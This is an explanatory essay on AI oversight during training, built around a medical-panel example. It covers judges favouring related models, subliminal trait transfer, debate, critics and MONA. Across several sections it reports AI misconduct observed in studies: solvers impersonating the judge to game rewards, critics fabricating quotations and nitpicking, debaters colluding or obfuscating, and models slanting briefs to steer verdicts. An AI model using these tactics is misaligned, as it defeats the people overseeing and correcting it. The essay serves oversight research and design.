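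Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, this time in 130 models. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions showed only slightly more overlap than easy ones, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so neither shows how similar the newest ones are.

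### Judges that favour their relatives

Mistakes that the assistant shares with the trained model can lead it to approve the model's bad answers. Researchers first studied this in the extreme case where a model judges its own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses "self-preference" for a model's tendency to favour its own text, and "self-recognition" for its ability to tell that text from text by people or other models. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, and neither requires a notion of self.

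Some self-preference is justified, because a capable model often writes the better answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates this from harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own objectively worse answer. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly. Stronger models answered badly less often, but when they did, they favoured their own answers more than weaker models did. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

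A different model used as the judge can still favor the model in training if the two make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues gave 8,707 difficult questions to 39 models in two forms. The multiple-choice answers showed how accurate each model was and how closely its mistakes resembled a judge's. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Models that were more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of that reflects accuracy, but after controlling for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice test and the Llama model 51%. Goel and colleagues did not establish that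 similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to the judge without also making it less capable.

One likely mechanism is that a judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, and rejects a right answer when it would have got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. An assistant that shares the trained model's mistakes therefore favours that model, but a less skilled assistant may also reject the model's good answers.

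### Favouritism through training data

Two models can also become related when one learns from text the other wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers, then had the large models compare these "students'" answers to two sets of open-ended questions.

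The paper's leakage score measures how much higher a judge's win rate for its own student is than the average win rate that the two judges in a pair give that student, as a percentage of that average. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and practically zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage is common but not universal.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. The score was 19.3% or 22.3% when that model was a student of the judge, 8.9% when the two were different models from the same series, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. The older judges were also weaker, so the more distant relationship may not explain the whole drop.

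The panel in the medical example only chooses between answers and doesn't write any for the trained model to copy. Li and colleagues tested a setup closer to this, in which the large models chose between pairs of answers and the students were trained on the choices. The score fell to 5.2%. The panel's own judgment would probably weaken the effect further, but if either the assistant or the trained model was fine-tuned on the other's text, the assistant may already favor the trained model before the first round.

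The judges did about as well as guessing when they tried to identify text from their own students, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. The reductions were smaller for Llama and Gemini. In the medical example, a developer could put both answers into one standard layout before the assistant reads them, as long as somebody checks that the rewriting hasn't changed a dose.

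At least one study, *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), appears to be a counterexample. It used a Gemini model to score how far eight Gemini models flattered their users, and checked a sample with DeepSeek V3. The Gemini judge was stricter than DeepSeek by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and was slightly harsher on its own generation of models. But all the responses came from Gemini models, so the judge may be strict with all models. The judge was also one of the eight models tested, a conflict of interest that Keough says his data can't resolve.

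### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might want to fine-tune a separate assistant on the trained model's answers, so that it learns what kind of text to expect. Filtering out the bad answers first may not stop the assistant from picking up the model's traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal far more often. In their experiments, this worked only when teacher and student shared a base model.

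Work in 2026 suggests that using a different base model may not be enough to solve the problem, but also that the problem may be narrower than it first seemed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the weights. The effect disappeared in their runs when they trained all the weights, and it often disappeared when they changed the system prompt. One student model taught to like wolves mentioned them in 97.9% of its answers under its training prompt, but in only 0.9% under another.

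Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the link to LoRA. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that smaller add-ons produced stronger transfer. On the same 25,800 number sequences, the student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. They attribute the effect to restricting how freely a model can change, and it also grew when they penalised large changes or added more data. Light fine-tuning may therefore be less safe than developers might reasonably expect.

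Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested which parts of a shared history matter, using small models whose starting weights and training data they could compare exactly. The table shows how often a student developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and how large the increase typically was in those cases.

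| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Separation greatly weakens the transfer but does not eliminate it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why. A trait such as a love of owls corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model. Pushing a model in that direction improved its predictions of its own number sequences more reliably than its predictions of a different model's.

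The protection was much weaker when Tang and colleagues had the student learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, not just from finished text. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more of the preference than one built from the student's own base model did.

Even choosing between existing texts can pass on a bias. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that only selects preference pairs from an existing dataset. It keeps the pairs for which telling a model to hold the bias makes the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. A student trained on these pairs acquires the bias. Verdicts that a panel reached with an assistant's help are also preference pairs, so a refreshed assistant trained on them might inherit biases as well as the panel's medical judgment.

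Nearly all these experiments involve harmless preferences, mostly for animals, and Tang's strongest results across Pythia models often needed so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. It is unknown whether a leaning towards aggressive treatment would pass on the same way. Still, it takes little effort to keep all of the trained model's outputs out of the assistant's fine-tuning data.

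### Judges told that low scores mean retraining

An assistant trained separately might still judge the trained model leniently if its prompt mentions the consequences of a bad verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. In one condition, they added to the prompt that models with consistently low scores would undergo mandatory retraining. On subtly harmful responses from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, one judge's rate of "unsafe" labels then fell from 33.1% to 26.0%, and the rates of the other two fell from 38.7% to 32.7%.

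The overall effect is smaller. Gupta and colleagues report an average fall of 3.0 points over HarmBench and a second benchmark, WildGuard, but their detailed results average to about 2.2 points, with 3.2 on HarmBench and 1.1 on WildGuard. Across 24 combinations of judge, benchmark and type of response, the judges became more lenient in 19, didn't change in three and became stricter in two. Some of the leniency was an improvement, since the judges also stopped flagging a few safe responses.

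It is also unclear whether the judges were trying to spare the model from retraining. A prompt saying that high scores would lead to wide deployment had a similar effect, so any mention of consequences may be enough to cause it. A keyword search of one judge's written reasoning found no mention of consequences in 4,560 judgments. That result is hard to trust, because the keywords included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which would be expected to appear occasionally in discussions of harmful requests. Whatever the cause, leaving the purpose of the verdicts out of the assistant's prompt is an easy precaution.

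### What a critic adds

Despite these risks, there is good evidence that AI criticism helps people find flaws. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a dedicated critic for computer code, partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, while catching about as many real bugs.

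That critic was a version of GPT-4, so it was closely related to the ChatGPT models whose code it reviewed, but it was evidently still useful. Its training may be part of the reason, since it was rewarded for finding inserted bugs whether or not anybody liked the program. A medical developer could similarly train an assistant on answers with planted errors instead of on the panel's verdicts. The assistant's reward would then not depend on how well the trained model does with the panel, although planted errors may not resemble the ones the trained model makes on its own.

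Later work is less reassuring about critics that lack the relevant knowledge. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that a model's accuracy as a judge closely tracked its performance on the task, so a critic is weakest on the questions it can't answer. People may also rely too much on a critic, depending partly on how its brief presents the evidence.

A model probably criticises its own answers worse than an equally skilled separate critic would. Its wrong answers are the cases where its own knowledge or reasoning failed, and harmful self-preference appears in those same cases. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models had relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. But two critics are rarely equally skilled, and in the same experiments larger models were generally better at criticising their own output, even though that output was harder to criticise.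 A strong model may therefore find more of its own flaws than a weak outsider would, but the flaws it misses are the ones that training can exploit. None of these studies compares self-criticism with criticism from an equally skilled outsider when people make the final decision, so a developer has to measure the difference.

### Measuring error overlap before choosing an assistant

A developer can make that measurement with cases whose correct answers are known. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pair of judge and model this way, since a judge that is reliable for one model may not be for another. For the medical panel, the developer could proceed as follows.

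1. Set aside settled cases that no candidate can have seen in training, including the kinds of hard case that the panel usually gets. If the trained model has the worse answer half the time, 800 cases will contain about 400 in which a good judge should reject it.
2. Have the specialists judge every case without help, and have each candidate assistant judge the same cases separately. Keep everybody's verdicts hidden from the others, and say nothing in the prompts about consequences.
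3. In the 400 cases where the trained model's answer is worse, count how often the specialists side with it, how often the candidate does, and how often both do.
4. In the other 400, count how often the candidate sides with the rival's worse answer. If it accepts 20% of the trained model's bad answers but only 10% of the rival's, it leans towards the trained model.
5. Choose the candidate with the fewest misses in common with the specialists, as long as it doesn't lean much. Then check it on fresh settled cases, because the best of several candidates may have been lucky.

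To allow for chance, Goel and colleagues start from a measure called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of cases on which two judges are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share that one would expect if their errors were independent. Then

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. The invented results below compare two candidates on the 400 cases where the trained model's answer is worse.

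| | Another fine-tune of the same base | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' misses | 120 | 120 |
| Candidate's misses | 80 | 112 |
| Common misses expected by chance | 24 | 34 |
| Common misses found | 61 | 40 |
| Error consistency *k* | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Judged on accuracy alone, the sibling is the better choice, because it misses 80 bad answers and the other developer's model misses 112. But the specialists still get 40 wrong with the other developer's model and 61 with the sibling. With 400 cases, the margins of error on these two counts are roughly 3 and 3.5 percentage points of all cases. With 100 cases, they would be twice as wide, and the choice would be close to a guess.

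Error consistency is enough when judges choose between two answers. If they name a diagnosis instead, two judges can be wrong in different ways, and a specialist who suspects one disease may well notice that the brief proposes another. Goel and colleagues designed a measure called CAPA for such questions. It counts two judges as agreeing only if they choose the same option, and it can account for each judge's confidence.

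A developer can also use settled cases to correct a judge's bias towards related models. Li and colleagues found that a GPT-4 judge wrongly favoured related models more often than it wrongly favoured others, by 17.8 percentage points. A correction fitted on a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt didn't help. Because the correction applies to a judge's scores, the developer of a medical assistant would have to apply it to any rating in the brief, and it can't reveal a flaw that the brief leaves out.

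The settled cases, where the right answer is known, may not be representative. Li and colleagues found the least favouritism on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on subjective ones, such as writing. When no test, such as a biopsy, can settle a choice, the assistant may therefore favour the trained model more than the settled cases show.

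## Adding an opponent that argues against the model

A separately trained assistant may share fewer of the trained model's blind spots, but it isn't rewarded for finding that model's mistakes. Debate adds this incentive by having a second AI argue with the model about an answer in front of a judge. Training rewards whichever system the judge sides with, so the second AI earns its reward by finding the model's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly.

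### One case from opening to reward

Suppose the panel has to choose a dose of a blood thinner for an 83-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg. The drug's label halves the dose for anyone who meets two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having poor kidney function. The trained model recommends the full dose and the rival answer recommends half. The debate could go as follows.

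1. A copy of the trained model defends the full dose in up to 100 words, citing a large trial in which that dose prevented strokes. Without seeing this, the opponent argues for the half dose and cites the label.
2. Each side then rebuts the other. The opponent points out that most patients in the trial were younger and heavier. The defender replies that the woman's kidneys work normally.
3. Both sides back up their claims with quotations. The opponent quotes the woman's age and weight from her record, and the dosing rule from the label. A program confirms that these words appear in the documents.
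4. The specialists read the exchange and vote. The woman meets two of the three conditions, so they choose the half dose.
5. The opponent receives a reward of 1 and the defender 0. The trained model's answer also earns 0, so training makes answers like it less probable than answers that win.

Researchers call this reward zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The openings are simultaneous because speaking second can be an advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had their debaters write at the same time for this reason in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In a common variant, proposer-critic debate, the trained model proposes an answer and the opponent only criticises it. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody argues back.

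### How an opponent makes slanting costly

Write *a* for everything the defender writes, *b* for everything the opponent writes, and *V(y, a, b)* for the probability that the panel then prefers the trained model's answer *y*. The defender earns *V* and the opponent earns 1 − *V*. If one set of weights θ produces the answer and both sides of the debate, the training update follows

$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[V\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[V\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V\,\nabla_\theta \log r_\theta(b)\big],$$

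where *q* and *r* are the probabilities of the two sides' texts. The constant 1 in the opponent's reward drops out on average. The assistance term is still there, so the trained model still influences what the panel reads. But a new term rewards text that lowers *V*, and a slanted defence gives the opponent something to attack.

Slanting can still help the model if the opponent doesn't expose it often enough. Suppose that quoting only the favourable trial raises the chance of a favourable verdict by 10 percentage points if nobody objects, but lowers it by 30 points if the opponent exposes the omission, because the specialists then distrust the rest of the defence. Slanting then raises the model's chances on average only if the opponent exposes it less than 10/(10 + 30), or 25%, of the time.

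To expose a slant, the opponent has to find it and show it within the word limit, and the specialists have to understand the objection. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, given that the previous ones did, the slant is exposed 34% of the time and slanting lowers the defender's score by 3.7 points on average. If the opponent finds only half the slants, that rate drops to 24.5% and slanting is just about worthwhile again. The dosing error is easy to expose with two numbers and one sentence, but a flaw in a trial's statistics might take several pages to explain.

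Judges may also respond to presentation when the evidence is the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. Adding jargon, fallacies or other rhetorical devices to one side's arguments shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. But Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how well these devices would work if the opponent could point them out.

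### When the opponent is a copy

The easiest opponent to set up is another copy of the trained model, and the zero-sum reward still cancels the incentive to favour one side. If the panel is choosing between more months of life and fewer weeks in hospital, the defender will present the choice in months of survival and the opponent in days at home. The specialists will read both, so neither framing becomes the default merely because the trained model tends to use it.

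However, the reward can't supply knowledge that both copies lack. If the model never learned that low weight affects the dose, neither copy will mention it. Using a copy as the opponent helps mainly when the model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in its answer.

A zero-sum reward also doesn't change when the judges change in a way that affects both sides equally. Suppose the panel is 82% accurate when debate starts, with 180 errors in favour of each side per 2,000 cases. The specialists then become more impressed by confident statistics, and both debaters learn to supply them. Errors rise to 250 in favour of each side. The panel still prefers the trained model in 1,000 cases, and each debater's average reward is unchanged, although accuracy has fallen to 75%. Only testing the panel on settled cases would reveal the drop. In its 2023 debate work, Anthropic described a similar safeguard,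 in which experimenters train the judge extensively on questions with known answers while the set of debaters stays fixed.

Other opponents reduce some of these problems, but each has a drawback.

| Opponent | Blind spots in common with the trained model | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that trains alongside the model | Nearly all | Common mistakes go unchallenged |
| A frozen copy | Those the model had at the start, unless it has since learned better | It falls behind, and the model can learn which flaws it never mentions |
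| A separately trained model | Fewer | It needs its own weights and training, and a difference in skill can decide the debate |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which frozen critics did no better than no critic, and concludes that the critic has to train alongside the model. This is evidence against a fixed opponent, but not against one that has separate weights and keeps learning. Such an opponent's reward pushes it to oppose the trained model, but it isn't fully independent because it still learns from verdicts on that model's answers.

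All of this assumes that the opponent argues against the model. Two debaters collude if neither points out the other's flaws. Neither gains from this in a single, strictly zero-sum debate, but in practice the total reward often varies. Penalties for long replies give both sides a reason to say less, and rules that let both sides win can reward agreement. Two copies of the same model might also share an aim other than the reward. A developer can keep the total reward constant, use an opponent from another model family, and plant known errors to see whether the opponent reports them. If it doesn't report them, the developer can't tell whether it colluded or failed to notice them, but either would disqualify it.

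Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test in which they instructed both debaters to mislead the judge. Training overrode the defender's instruction, and its answers peaked at about the same accuracy as without the instructions. But the critic kept inventing errors, and the judge became less reliable. Models that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than models that were only prompted to.

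### The theoretical case

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with limited memory and unlimited time. One such problem is finding who wins certain board games under perfect play. There are too many lines of play to check them all, but a judge can watch two perfect players play one game and see who wins. Similarly, an opponent can dispute one step in an argument, then a smaller step within that one, until the judge can check what is left.

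In a small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had no other input. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The theoretical result requires perfect play, and real debaters can't solve every subproblem. A dishonest debater can build an argument in which both sides know there is a mistake but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime. But a dishonest debater can claim that it is, divide the possible factors into intervals, and assert that none contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent has to find a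 factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

A medical model could similarly base a recommendation on claims about 60 studies, one of which is false. An opponent that can't tell which claim is false and challenges one at random exposes the error in one debate out of 60.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one solution, a protocol in which the side with the right answer has the higher expected reward even when its computation is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the protocol requires debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. Debate then loses its main convenience, which is that the judge looks only at the disputed step.

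### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps that convenience by giving the opponent an easier job. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim further. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check. If the prover named the direction of the estimator's error correctly, it gains in proportion to the error, and otherwise it loses the same amount.

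Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides a mistake the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover gets very little reward because it can't point to a large error in the estimates.

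The guarantee depends on a quantity ρ, which measures how sensitive an argument is to mistakes in its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A chain of ten claims that must all be true has ρ = 10. A claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For an argument of depth *d*, an honest prover can secure an expected reward of at least

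$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}},$$

whatever the estimator does. A prover that gives wrong answers can't do as well on average against a suitable estimator, apart from an error term η that more computation can reduce. With *d* = 3, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/256 for the majority argument and only 1/10,000 for the chain.

These results need several assumptions.

- The honest prover knows the answer to every subclaim it uses.
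- It can find at least one sufficiently stable way of splitting the problem. If it can't, the protocol rejects a true claim, but a false claim still fails.
- People judge the smallest claims correctly.
- Training reaches the equilibrium in the theorem, where the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator responds to it.

Each claim must also have few subclaims, because the estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where *q* is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

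The panel would satisfy the third assumption least often. Specialists can easily check a laboratory value, but they can misjudge whether a trial's patients resemble the patient in question, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply if their errors follow a pattern.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate in practice. They used separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator, and stronger AI models to check the final claims about long reading passages. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and what gradient training can learn, and argue that the model's size isn't the whole explanation. That is plausible, but the two causes are hard to separate with a model this small.

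### Gains from evidence the judge could not see

Many of the best results for debate come from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI debaters quote from stories that the judges had not read. AI judges answered 76% of questions correctly, up from 48% without a debate, and human judges answered 88% correctly, up from 60%. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

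In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters and a better-calibrated judge. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but consultancy training produced no comparable gain.

In such experiments, an opponent can help just by quoting a passage that the judge would otherwise never see. The medical panel already has the patient's record, so quoting from it would help only when the specialists overlook something or don't have time to read everything.

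### Results when the judge sees everything

Debate helps less reliably when the judge and debaters have the same information. In 2024, a team led by Kenton tested weak AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when debate helps. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They measured the judge's success by macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They compared debate with consultancy.

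| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With the first three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 points less often. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and judges checked the work much less often once a critic had spoken. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest measuring whether an opponent spots bad answers that the specialists miss, and whether the specialists verify its objections,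 before using it with a panel.

The critic in this study could agree with the answer, and both sides could win, so the results reflect the effect of a second opinion more than the effect of zero-sum incentives. Also, no model was trained on the verdicts.

### Human judges outside their expertise

People have also judged debates on subjects they know little about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and colleagues, human judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims. They were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. When a consultant argued against the judge's initial belief, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

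Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, with three turns each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may come from people abandoning a wrong first impression without learning which claim was right.

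In their experiments, combining individual verdicts by majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting votes by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing, so the nine specialists should probably vote before they talk.

AI judges in the same study benefited less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. A developer who replaces the panel with a weaker AI to save money can't assume that the results for human judges will apply to it.

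### Training a model through debate

Few of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts, the stage at which steering would develop. Kenton and colleagues did this with competition-style mathematics, where they could check answers without showing them to the judge. They trained one Gemini model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and used a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, they trained the solver against the same judge without a critic.

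Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when training used the right answers directly. What happened after the peak matters more than the two-point gain, because in real use nobody would know the right answers, so a developer couldn't simply stop training at the peak. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and accuracy held up.

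The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, and restoring the balance took limits of up to 150 words. It learned from the reward to nitpick, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Against a weakened judge, it fabricated quotations, so a medical developer should have a program check the critic's quotations. Adding a rebuttal from the solver made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe similar problems in concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, where solutions became more accurate even though the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

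*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) found no benefit from the competitive part of training. In blinded comparisons, the model trained with competition won 28 times, lost 29 times and tied nine times. An apparent 29% advantage in a sample of 18 reversed when the sample grew to 29. The study is small, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

### What debate costs

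A debate with three 100-word turns per side is 600 words long, which a specialist can read in about two and a half minutes. If nine specialists each read 2,000 debates, that adds up to 750 hours a round, not counting time spent checking quotations. A single critique would take less time to read, and Elasky and colleagues found that it provided nearly all of the benefit without rebuttals. They didn't test this during training, and the weakened judge in the Gemini experiment did need a rebuttal, so a developer should be more cautious about dropping rebuttals if the critic is learning from the verdicts.

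Training also takes longer. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch improved the solver's answers. Separate weights for the opponent would double the memory required.

Finally, debate may be no more accurate than showing raters the evidence. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, debate neither helped nor hurt the raters, whereas search results and quotations made them more accurate. A developer should therefore use settled cases to compare debate with both plain quotations and the assistant's brief, and count how many errors favour each side. Suppose the panel is 79% accurate with debate, with 210 errors favouring the trained model and 210 going against it, and 82% accurate with a brief, with every error favouring the model. The brief produces 60 more correct verdicts per round, but its one-sided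 errors steer the training.

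## Rewarding each step by approval given before the outcome

An opponent makes it riskier for the model to slant a brief, but training still reinforces a slanted brief whenever the panel sides with the model. A developer can instead have someone read each brief before the panel votes and forecast how much it will help the specialists decide well. This forecast, or approval, is the brief's entire reward, and the vote doesn't change it.

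At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used this idea in a training method called *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimization is myopic because training credits an action only with its immediate reward, but the approver considers where the action is likely to lead. Paul Christiano had proposed something similar in 2014, called approval-directed agents, which learn from a person's rating of an action instead of from its results.

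### Hacks that need more than one step

To apply the method to the medical example, suppose the trained model is also the assistant and writes the brief before it answers. The brief sets out the evidence on the treatments available to the patient. The model then recommends one, and the panel compares this answer with the rival's.

Suppose the brief leaves out two trials that found a drug ineffective in older patients, and the answer then recommends that drug for an 80-year-old man. The specialists would have rejected the answer if the brief had been complete, and the omission gains the model nothing unless the answer exploits it. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy earns a high total reward through at least two steps that are each necessary but not enough alone. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward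 by itself, as when an answer sounds more certain than the evidence allows.

MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah justify this by arguing that single actions are easier to evaluate and usually do less damage. A single action offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation than a long plan, which can lead to situations that no human has ever had to judge. The developer can also choose steps small enough that no single one has much effect.

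### The two objectives

Let $r_i$ be the reward that follows action $a_i$, and let *T* be the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises the expected total of present and future rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T\big],$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Setting γ to 0 leaves only $\mathbb{E}[r_i]$. A model trained on that alone has little reason to write a useful brief, because a brief earns next to nothing until somebody uses it. MONA therefore adds approval to the immediate reward and maximises

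$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_i^I + r_i^A\big].$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the instantaneous reward, such as a penalty for exceeding the word limit, and $r_i^A$ is the approver's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. In practice a single score can cover both.

Write *A(a)* for the approval of brief *a* and *V(y, a)* for the probability that the panel then prefers answer *y*. The training update becomes

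$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[A(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[V(y,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid a)\big].$$

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the brief's term would contain *A + V*. MONA removes the *V*, so the panel's verdict no longer reinforces the brief. This change takes little engineering. Farquhar and colleagues split each recorded episode into one-step episodes and ran the usual training algorithm on them.

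Suppose a favourable verdict is worth 1, future rewards count in full, and the model can write either of two briefs.

| Brief | Approval | Chance of a favourable verdict | Total under ordinary training | Reward under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Slanted | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

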